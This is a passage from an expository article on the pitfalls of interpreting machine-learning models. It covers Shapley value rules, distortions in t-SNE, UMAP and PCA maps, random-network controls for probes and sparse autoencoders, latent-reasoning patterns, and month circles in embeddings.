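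Haufe and colleagues conclude that an explanation method should identify an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with the outcome. They call this the statistical association property and argue that common uses of explanations require it. In a hiring model, for example, a large weight on sex does not show whether the model favours one sex or uses sex to remove sex-related differences from another input, which could make its decisions fairer.

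This is a strong argument against reading a heat map as a list of things related to the outcome, but a weaker one against reading it as a description of the model. The output x₁ − x₂ depends on x₂, so an explanation that gave x₂ no importance would leave out half of the formula.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have disagreed in much the same way about Shapley values, a popular way to divide a prediction among a model's inputs. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among the players. To explain a prediction, a program starts from the model's average output and reveals the inputs one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over every possible order.

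The method needs a rule for filling in the inputs that are still unknown. The observational rule uses values that usually accompany the known ones. The interventional rule draws values without regard to the known ones, as if somebody had set the known inputs by hand. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that such choices lead to many different Shapley values for the same prediction.

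Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model like network A, whose output is x₁, in data where x₁ and x₂ always agree. The output for the input (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between x₁ and x₂. Under the observational rule, knowing that x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1, so it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. If x₁ is already known, x₂ adds nothing. The rule averages these two contributions, 0.5 and 0, so x₂ gets 0.25, half the credit, although the model never uses it. Under the interventional rule, x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 0.5. Janzing and colleagues prefer this rule because they want to explain the program, and its inputs cause its output regardless of what happens outside the computer.

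Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice between the interventional and observational rules depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on the age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement of 25,535 people in the United States to predict death within five years. The interventional rule gave no credit to body mass index, which the model did not receive, but the observational rule did, because body mass index is correlated with inputs the model used. The observational rule could therefore help someone check whether a model indirectly depends on a characteristic, such as race, that its developers deliberately left out.

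For bank lending, Chen and colleagues recommend explanations that are true to the model. They ranked each loan applicant's characteristics by interventional and by observational Shapley values, then set the characteristics to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was a fair test of whether the explanations described the model, but it did not measure whether real applicants would repay.

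"True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends being true to the data for biological discovery. The researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, chosen at random. They then fitted a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking, which is true to the data, recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the model had ignored. But it gives credit to every correlated gene, whether or not that gene affects the response, so it is better suited to shortlisting genes for experiments than to identifying causes.

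Critics of the interventional rule say it tests the model on impossible combinations, such as a very large waist with a very low body mass index, where the model's behaviour may mean little. Both rules remain in use; *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, compares them on US census data.

Neither rule solves the suppressor problem. In the second row of the suppressor table, x₁ is 0, x₂ is −1 and the output is 1, while the average output is 0. The interventional rule gives all the credit to x₂ and none to x₁, because x₁ is at its average value. The observational rule gives each input 0.5, because the outcome can't be determined from either one alone but can be from both together. An attribution can therefore be true to the data in Chen and colleagues' sense without satisfying the statistical association property.

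Neither rule shows what would happen if people changed their lives. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change to get the loan, and what would make them better able to repay it. An explanation of the model can help with the first question, but the second depends on how income, debts and spending actually affect one another. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that, in general, recommending such changes requires complete knowledge of those causal relations, which observational data alone cannot provide.

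## Distances, clusters and shapes on a flattened map

A flattened map can mislead even a reader who makes no causal claims. Fitting vectors with hundreds of dimensions onto a page changes the distances between them. Two groups may look far apart on the map but differ only slightly in the model, or overlap on the map but be easy to separate in the model's activations.

How much a reader can infer depends on the method that placed the dots. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) examined citations in 21,249 papers outside computer science, mathematics and engineering. The three most cited methods were principal component analysis, t-SNE and UMAP.

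### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and uses these two as the axes of the map. Each axis is a fixed weighted sum of the original activations, so a step of a given length to the right represents the same change in that sum anywhere on the map. The map omits all variation in other directions, as a photograph taken from directly above hides differences in height.

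PCA leaves out some directions, which can only shorten distances. Dots on a PCA map are therefore at least as far apart in the model as they appear, so a gap between two groups on the map also exists in the original vectors. Groups that overlap on the map may still be separate in the model. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) gives an example with ten artificial clusters, which PCA merges into a single cloud and t-SNE draws as separate groups.

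### How t-SNE positions the dots

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, in 2008. They designed it to keep neighbours together rather than to preserve distances. It has four steps:

1. Convert distances in the original space into neighbour probabilities. For point i, the probability of picking j as a neighbour is p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ/2σᵢ²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all other points. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the program sets σᵢ for each point to match it. Averaging the two directions and dividing by the number of points gives one value, p, for each pair, and all these values add up to 1.
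2. Calculate a similar value, q, for each pair of dots on the page. It is 1/(1 + e²), where e is the distance between the dots, divided by the sum of this expression over all pairs.
3. Measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all pairs. This cost is zero if q equals p everywhere.
4. Start from random positions and repeatedly move the dots to lower the cost. Pairs with p greater than q attract each other, and pairs with q greater than p repel each other. During the first steps, the program usually multiplies every p by a constant such as 12, which pulls clusters together. This is called early exaggeration.

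The loss function treats the two kinds of error differently. If a pair has p = 0.1 but its dots are so far apart that q = 0.001, it adds 0.1 × ln(100), or about 0.46, to the loss. If instead p = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the pair's own term is 0.001 × ln(0.01), or about −0.005, so it adds practically nothing directly.

The second case carries an indirect penalty, because the q values must add up to 1 and this pair leaves less for the others. If all other pairs share the remainder in the correct proportions, the total penalty is 0.37 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. Separating two neighbours is therefore penalised nearly four times as heavily as drawing two distant points side by side.

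The formulas for p and q also stretch gaps. Suppose two points lie at distances 1 and 3 from a third, for which σ = 1. The nearer point's neighbour probability is e⁴, or about 55, times the farther point's. If the map reproduces this ratio and places the nearer point 1 unit from the third, it must place the farther point about 10.4 units away rather than 3, since 1 + 10.4² is about 55 times 1 + 1².

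t-SNE also evens out differences in density because it chooses σ separately for each point. *t-viSNE* (2020) includes an example in which three artificial clusters with different spreads appear roughly the same size on the map. The area of a cluster on such a map is therefore poor evidence of how varied its members are.

### How UMAP differs

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) first links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. It gives unlinked pairs a similarity of zero and, unlike t-SNE, does not make the similarities add up to 1 across the dataset. To place the dots on the map, the program repeatedly picks a linked pair, pulls its two dots together and pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen dots.

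Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out the loss function that UMAP minimises in practice and found that it gives repulsion much less weight than the one UMAP's designers published. The map depends almost entirely on which points are linked. When they reversed the strengths of the links in a dataset of roundworm cells, so that the strongest became the weakest, the map looked much the same.

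They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points from a flat ring, which was already two-dimensional, and started the points in their correct positions. UMAP still squeezed the ring's band nearly to a line. It did the same to data from one type of roundworm cell, which varies in two dimensions on a PCA map. A thin strand on a UMAP map may therefore be a product of the method rather than a sign that the points form a sequence.

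### The proof that t-SNE exaggerates clusters

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE map cannot show how strongly the original data are clustered. The paper measures this strength with the silhouette score. For each point, a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is b − a divided by the larger of a and b, and the dataset's score is the average over all points. A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they are hardly separate.

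Bergam and colleagues show how to construct an "impostor" of any clustered dataset. The impostor has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps, but its silhouette score can be made an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. This holds for every perplexity and every map the program could settle on. The proof assumes that t-SNE uses ordinary straight-line distances between the original vectors, and that these vectors can have almost as many dimensions as there are points.

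The construction adds the same constant, C, to the squared distance between every pair of points. This multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels out, so the probabilities and the map stay the same. For example, take two clusters with points 1 unit apart within each cluster and 3 units apart between clusters, and let C be 100.

| | Original data | Impostor |
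|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 109 |
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |

t-SNE produces the same map for the original data and for an impostor dataset with much less separation between clusters. The clusters in the original are three times as far apart as the points within them, but those in the impostor are only 4% farther apart than the points within them. Bergam and colleagues made such an impostor from real measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from that of the real cells.

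The impostor still has some cluster structure, because adding a constant does not change the order of the distances, and each point's nearest neighbours are still the members of its own cluster. The result is therefore more about how strong clusters are than whether they exist. Ignoring the constant can even help t-SNE, since random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. As Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, t-SNE may then reveal groups that the noise would otherwise hide.

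A more serious problem arises when all the data points are almost equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues prove that any map t-SNE can produce can come from such data. They changed the squared distances among 200 equidistant points by at most 1% and got strikingly different maps. Points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equidistant.

A few unusual points can also distort a map or be hidden by it. In a 2,000-dimensional dataset of 400 points in two clusters, adding one point at the overall average destroyed the visible clusters, because that point became the nearest neighbour of most others. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, the 50 fraudulent ones were extreme outliers, but t-SNE mixed them with the rest, whereas PCA kept most of them apart.

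These results do not carry over exactly when researchers run PCA before t-SNE, as many do, because the impostor's map is then no longer identical. In experiments, however, data with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps. UMAP also produced similar clusters for the blood cells and their impostor, though in different positions.

### How t-SNE can also recover clusters

Arora and colleagues had earlier proved that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters. They assume that distances within each cluster are nearly equal, that distances between clusters are somewhat larger, that no cluster is very small, and that the program uses early exaggeration. With high probability, points in the same cluster then end up at most half as far from each other as from points in other clusters.

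Both proofs can be right because they address different inferences. Arora and colleagues start with clustered data and predict the map, whereas someone looking at a map wants to infer the data. That inference fails if weakly clustered data can produce the same map. Arora and colleagues' guarantee also covers some clusters that many people would call weak. For round, bell-shaped clusters in 10,000 dimensions, a typical point lies 100 units from the centre of its cluster, but the guarantee requires the centres to be only about 10 units apart, leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors.

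Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, add that when all points are equally far apart, the map that minimises t-SNE's objective puts them all in the same place. Something similar happens to random points on a high-dimensional sphere, even when a thin band around the equator is removed to leave two separate caps. Li and Mossel's numerical examples mostly suggest that the dots crowd together but that the two caps can still be told apart after zooming in. Within each cap, most dots have a close neighbour that was not close to them originally, so a map that separates groups correctly can still misrepresent which points are neighbours.

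### How researchers read these maps

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) presents a model that detects fraudulent job postings, along with a t-SNE map of the model's embeddings. The paper interprets long, continuous shapes among the fraudulent postings as a sign that scams vary along a spectrum, and dense regions as frequent patterns. The interpretation may be correct, but the map is weak evidence for it. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* notes that t-SNE and UMAP are known to have faults that can hide differences in density and show trajectories that don't exist in the data.

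To see how scientists use flattened maps, Cashman and colleagues closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They found that 46 papers (65%) compared clusters on the map and 34 (48%) gave meaning to its overall layout, such as its axes or quadrants. These are counts of uses, not of errors, and many of the maps came from PCA, whose axes do have a constant meaning. But Cashman and colleagues also describe several kinds of misuse:

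- Researchers commonly treated the distance between two clusters as meaningful on maps that do not preserve such distances.
- They widely used PCA to look for clusters, although it often merges them.
- Some gave meaning to the axes of t-SNE or UMAP maps, which have none.
- Several ran statistical tests on flattened data instead of the original data.

Researchers most commonly treated visible separation as confirmation that the data distinguish known groups. Many did not report settings such as perplexity. Most of them probably used the defaults, but readers cannot rule out that some chose the settings that gave the expected picture.

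Such misreadings can matter outside science. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (Nylund, Correll and Padilla, 2026) mentions a large study of American volunteers' genomes that included a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. The colours formed neat clusters, which critics said falsely implied that race is biologically determined. Nylund and colleagues attribute the clusters to UMAP.

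### The dispute over gene-expression maps

Biologists often use t-SNE and UMAP to map gene-expression data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) measured how much these maps distort such data and concluded that the maps are counterproductive even for exploration.

Chari and Pachter first compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original data. Their measure, the Jaccard distance, is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they share no cells. The average was consistently above 0.7, a value at which the lists share only about 14 of the 30 cells. They also ranked cell types by their distance from one another. The correlation between the rankings on the map and in the original data was 0.4 or less. Within small groups of cells, the ratio of the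 largest distance to the smallest grew 4-fold to 200-fold.

The settings mattered too. For example, some groups of cells seemed to be present under only one experimental condition when the program used 5 neighbours, but not when it used 50.

For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant while preserving the original distances as well as possible. On two measures of how well a map preserves distances between and within cell types, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP. They took this as evidence that the shapes on ordinary maps are arbitrary.

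Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. Instead, they predicted each cell's type from its 10 nearest neighbours on the map. The predictions were correct more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for PCA. The cell types in the real datasets came from earlier cluster analyses, which could have biased the comparison, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusions.

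This reply convincingly answers the elephant argument, but Lause and colleagues agree that the maps distort distances. Their results also show that the maps only partly preserve neighbourhoods. On every map, fewer than 40% of a cell's 10 nearest neighbours were among its 10 nearest in the original data. A biologist can reasonably infer from a t-SNE map that a cell is surrounded by cells of its own type, but not which cell it resembles most.

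### What to check before trusting a map

Local neighbourhoods are therefore the most useful part of a t-SNE or UMAP map, and the best way to check them is against the original vectors, as with the income levels on the life2vec map. Anyone with the activations can list the nearest neighbours of a few dots in the original space and count how many are also neighbours on the map. Claims about whole groups also need to be checked against the original vectors. If two clusters look far apart on the map, the average distance between their members in the original space shows whether they are.

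Using more than one measure helps, because distances in high-dimensional data can be hard to interpret. In the impostor example, the silhouette score was only 0.04, although every point's nearest neighbours belonged to its own cluster. A reader might conclude from the score alone that there were no groups, or from the neighbours alone that the groups were far apart.

Distortion scores summarise how a whole map differs from the original data. Trustworthiness falls when dots are neighbours on the map but not in the original data, and continuity falls when original neighbours are far apart on the map. Stress measures the mismatch between original and drawn distances. These scores are useful for comparing maps, but *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) points out that it is hard to know what a stress of 0.2 means for a single map.

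Van der Hoorn and colleagues propose a way to find out why expected clusters are missing. Before placing points on the map, t-SNE and UMAP calculate which points are neighbours and how strongly to link them. Researchers can use known labels to check whether these links mostly join points of the same group. If they do not, the problem lies in the data, the labels or the settings. If they do but the groups still overlap on the map, the problem arose when the program placed the points.

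A map with good quality scores can still be unstable. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), t-SNE generally scored higher than UMAP on trustworthiness and continuity, but adding noise to the data altered the trajectories on t-SNE maps, and duplicating outliers changed the clusters. Researchers should therefore make several maps with different random seeds and settings, and discount any pattern that appears in only a few of them.

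Nylund and colleagues tested this kind of stability by running UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. The number of visible clusters changed from run to run on some datasets, while on others UMAP was consistently wrong. For points drawn from a single bell-shaped cloud, 1,000 runs gave nearly the same map, with dense and sparse areas that reflected only chance variation in the sample. Changing the seed cannot expose this error because every run uses the same points. Nylund and colleagues recommend changing the data slightly as well, and found that adding 1% or 5% noise reduced such false patterns without much loss of quality. A cluster that still appears after all these checks is probably a real feature of the vectors, although even an untrained network can produce one.

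## Patterns that appear without the supposed mechanism

A cluster or a direction can be a real feature of a model's vectors without revealing anything about what the model has learned. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) demonstrates a similar problem in neuroscience. The researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling.

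Researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs, with rest periods in between. They tested each of the scan's 8,064 voxels (small blocks of the image) for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. Sixteen voxels passed the usual threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. A voxel with no real response has a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing, so about eight should pass by luck. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, so false positives form clusters that look like active brain regions. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a much more lenient threshold.

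Many neuroscientists were leaving out this correction. In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used it. People have since often cited the salmon as proof that brain scans are unreliable, although Bennett and colleagues argued only that researchers should correct for multiple tests. *Go Figure*, an article on images in neuroscience, partly attributes this misreading to the study's only picture, which shows the voxels that passed before the correction but not the empty map after it.

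### A language model with random weights

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT, a language model. They gave BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They then averaged the activations over each sentence, found the principal components at every layer and tested whether each component correlated with the review's sentiment. Several correlations were "significant" at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

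The significant components closely resemble the salmon's voxels. At this threshold, about one test in 20 comes out significant by chance, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests. The probe succeeded for a different reason. Even in a random network, the activations depend on the words in the sentence, and words such as "awful" carry information about sentiment. The probe, rather than BERT, learned from the labels how those activations relate to sentiment.

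Researchers can apply the same analysis to a control network, such as Random BERT, that they know lacks the supposed mechanism. Suppose we think a network is equally likely to have a mechanism or not, and that a pattern appears in 90% of networks that have it. If the pattern also appears in 90% of networks without the mechanism, finding it leaves the probability of the mechanism at 50%. If it appears in only 10% of them, finding it raises that probability to 90%. Most patterns vary in strength, so the useful comparison is usually how much stronger the pattern is in the trained network than in the controls.

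A pattern that also appears in controls is not evidence for or against the mechanism. The trained network may still have the mechanism, but researchers would need another way to find it.

A pattern that is absent from the controls is still only an association. In the earlier example of network A, the activation h₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with the output but no effect on it. A confounder in the data produced the correlation. A control with random activations would show no such correlation, which would rule out the idea that any network would show the pattern. The comparison would not show that h₂ affects the output, because it cannot rule out a confounder.

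### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Méloux and colleagues separate four problems that researchers often group together:

- Estimation error comes from random variation or a missing correction, as with the significant components in random BERT.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly. This could happen if researchers look for a single direction when the network stores a property along a curve.
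- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between the estimand and the claim means that researchers measured one thing and reported another, such as treating a decodable concept as one that the network computes.

Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and control networks expose many mismatches. Reporting how badly the best explanation fits would reveal misspecification. Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the deepest problem because neither larger samples nor random controls solve it.

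One example is a tiny network that copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting one unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other unit still has the input's value. A researcher could therefore explain the network's behaviour with either unit alone, and both explanations would predict every output. A better test is to set one unit to 1 when the input is 0. This changes the output to 1 for either unit, so both must be connected to the output.

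### Comparing a probe with 100 random networks

To turn the argument from controls into a statistical test, Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the whole analysis on many random networks. The p-value is one plus the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one, divided by one plus the total number of random networks. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. They tried this on three probes:

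- **Sentiment in BERT:** Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks.
- **Parts of speech in BERT:** Only the middle layers were significantly better than random networks.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160m, a small language model:** A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers, while the trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones.

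In the test on places, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison isolates what the later layers add to the geography already in the embeddings. A completely random network would have tested whether training contributed anything. Researchers need a control that lacks the specific thing they are making a claim about.

The sentiment result shows that beating random guessing was far too easy to count as evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something that the test missed. Much of the information is already in the words, which leaves little room for a trained network to do better, and averaging over a sentence may discard what the network adds. Other methods can also appear to work without using anything the model learned. Some heat maps, for example, still look plausible after researchers randomise the model's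 weights.

### Sparse autoencoders on random models

Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few active features at a time, often produce features that are easy to describe. Researchers commonly treat this as a sign that the features are meaningful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the idea on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

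- the ordinary trained model
- a model in which random numbers, with the same average and spread as the originals, replaced all the weights
- a similar random model that kept the trained embeddings
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with a new random vector in place of a token's embedding every time the token appeared

A language model used text that activated a feature to write a description of it, for a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages activated the feature. The score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

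In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three versions with random weights overlapped. Only the version with constantly changing embeddings scored near 0.5. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

The scores may have been so similar because many features from the random models responded to a single token, such as "small" or "tasks", which made them very easy to describe. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that token. Changing the token's embedding each time it appears destroys this consistency.

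Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and accurate descriptions. Entropy stayed low in the random models. So training did change the features, but the average description score did not reflect the change. A tidy gallery for one feature is even weaker evidence, because a feature for the word "small" in a random network would have one too.

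In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the model. An autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction and combines the directions of the active features to rebuild the activations. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a trained language model, but fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

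The table gives results for one type of autoencoder at one layer. Rebuilding is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Reading a concept is the accuracy of predicting a concept such as sentiment from the single best feature, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score is high if changing features alters one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others, such as its language.

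| Autoencoder | Rebuilding | Reading a concept | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of features scored 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.87 for the best partly random one. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the partly random autoencoders "match" the trained ones. Their headline comparison uses the best partly random version for each measure, and no single version comes close on all of them. Across all the models and layers they tested, the fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons for rebuilding, 21 of 30 for reading a concept and 20 of 30 for editing.

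The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, which leaves much room to learn. However, raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduces that 0.6 to about 0.3, and the scores for reading and editing still fell only to 0.64 and 0.68. This suggests that a good score on these tests is weak evidence of meaningful features, because much of the score can be achieved without them.

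An experiment on artificial data supports this more directly. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The features they recovered were mostly common ones. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how autoencoders are evaluated, "not a verdict against SAEs".

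### Latent reasoning

Many language models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps. A latent reasoning model instead feeds an internal vector back in as its next input, repeats this several times and then answers. Each of these vectors is called a latent thought. Nobody can read latent thoughts directly, so researchers have looked for patterns that would reveal the reasoning.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, re-examined two such patterns, one in a model called Coconut and one in a model called CODI. Coconut's training gradually replaces written steps with latent thoughts, while CODI learns to compress its written reasoning into them. The researchers built both from GPT-2 small, an early language model, with six latent thoughts. They trained separate versions to follow links through a graph and to solve arithmetic word problems,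 and compared them with these controls:

- **Pause model:** This has Coconut's training schedule but uses learned tokens in place of latent thoughts, so it never feeds a vector back.
- **Altered-schedule model:** This feeds vectors back as Coconut does, but its training mixes in other stages of the schedule 30% of the time.
- **Ordinary GPT-2 and written-reasoning GPT-2:** Neither has any training with latent thoughts.

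#### The search-like pattern

Coconut's developers had suggested that it explores a graph by breadth-first search, which checks everything one link away, then everything two links away, and so on. Their evidence came from interrupting the model after each latent thought and measuring the probability it gave to each possible next point in the graph. The probability was spread over several points early on and later concentrated on those that led to the target.

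Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in Coconut, but also in the pause model, which cannot feed vectors back. The altered-schedule model can, but it showed the opposite pattern, with probabilities that started high and fell with depth. Feeding vectors back is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the pattern, which seems to depend more on the training schedule. Most of the probability was also on points leading to the target, whereas a model tracking several routes should have given some to points that don't lead there.

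#### The scratchpad-like pattern

CODI was said to use its latent thoughts as a scratchpad for intermediate results. If a problem requires 3 × 4 and then 12 + 5, for example, one thought might store 12 and a later one 17. To look for these numbers, researchers pass each thought through the model's output layer, which normally predicts the next token, and check which token scores highest.

The tokens often matched intermediate results in CODI, but they matched even more often in the pause model. The alternation from step to step that researchers had noticed in CODI also appeared in Coconut, the altered-schedule model and the written-reasoning model. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the written steps much less closely at later steps.

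Ordinary GPT-2 showed almost nothing on either test, so if it had been the only control, both patterns would have looked specific to latent reasoning. The pause model was a much better control because it differed from Coconut mainly in the part that was supposed to explain the search.

#### Removing the latent thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent thoughts, or the pause model's tokens, and measured accuracy again.

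| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause model | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Altered-schedule model | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut does not need its latent thoughts to solve the graph task, so a search carried out in them cannot explain its 98% accuracy. On arithmetic, its accuracy collapses without them, so they clearly matter there, but this does not show that they work as a scratchpad. Some of the drop may come from putting the model in an unfamiliar situation. The altered-schedule model, which had more varied training, did better on arithmetic without its thoughts.

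A model might use its thoughts when they are present and compute the answer another way when they are missing. To check this, the researchers ran each model on a different problem and patched in activations from the original problem. On the graph task, patching the prompt largely restored the original output, but patching the thoughts had no such effect. On arithmetic, Coconut, CODI and the altered-schedule model all recovered more of the original output when all the thoughts were patched together than when the prompt was patched.

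Even on the graph task, large changes to the thoughts could change the answer. Aswal and colleagues amplified the thoughts' activations by up to 100 times along the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive. Strong amplification along these directions changed the answers of Coconut and the pause model much more often than amplification along random directions did. Because these changes were so extreme, they don't show that the thoughts normally influence the answer. In normal runs on this task, Coconut's thoughts barely changed from one step to the next, except along the sensitive directions.

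These experiments are strong evidence against inferring from the patterns alone that a model is using a search or a scratchpad. But they cover small models with few latent thoughts, and larger models might reason differently.

### A circle of months from word counts

Like random weights and matched training, a very simple model can serve as a control, by showing that a pattern needs no elaborate mechanism. For instance, when researchers plot a language model's representations of the twelve months, they often find a circle in calendar order. The circle alone does not establish that the model has learned a clock-like mechanism for reasoning about dates.

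*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found the same circle in word embeddings learned only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. These embeddings are a list of vectors, with no later layers to calculate anything from them.

The circle comes from a regularity in the text. How often two months appear together, adjusted for how common each one is, depends mainly on the time between them. January is associated with February about as strongly as June is with July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the strength of their association about the same.

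Four seasons are enough to show how this produces a circle. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. Word embeddings approximately reproduce associations as dot products, the sums of the products of matching entries. These vectors do so exactly:

- spring: (1, 0)
- summer: (0, 1)
- autumn: (−1, 0)
- winter: (0, −1)

Spring has a dot product of 0 with summer and −1 with autumn. The points for the four seasons lie on a circle in the right order, and any other solution is the same circle rotated or reflected. The calculation used only the table of associations, not dates or the order of the seasons.

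For months, the mathematics gives a pair of coordinates proportional to cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12), where t is the month number, and together they trace one circle a year. Further coordinates complete two or more cycles a year, but they are smaller when the association falls off smoothly with time, so a PCA map shows mainly the circle. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the same theory predicts an open curve. Something similar may explain the ordered curve of income levels on the life2vec map.

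Karkada and colleagues took word statistics from Wikipedia, deleted all the associations between one month and another, and still recovered a circle of months in the correct order. (They left out May, which is also a common verb.) Other words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

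The theory's proof covers only simple word embeddings, but its predictions closely match the shapes in large language models, so the statistics of text are a good explanation for why the months form a circle. The circle is therefore poor evidence that a model has a mechanism for calendar arithmetic.

But a model can use a structure inherited from its data. Moving five months forward from November is the same as turning five-twelfths of the way round the circle of months, so a later layer that could perform this rotation would have a simple way to get to April. Karkada and colleagues make this point and cite work in which language models use such geometry to do arithmetic and to decide where to break a line. Word counts can explain why the circle exists, but finding out whether a model uses it requires moving a representation around the circle and checking whether the answer changes to match.

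## Information that can be read out and information the model uses

A probe might read the month perfectly from a language model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information to answer a question about dates. A model can also use information that a probe cannot decode.

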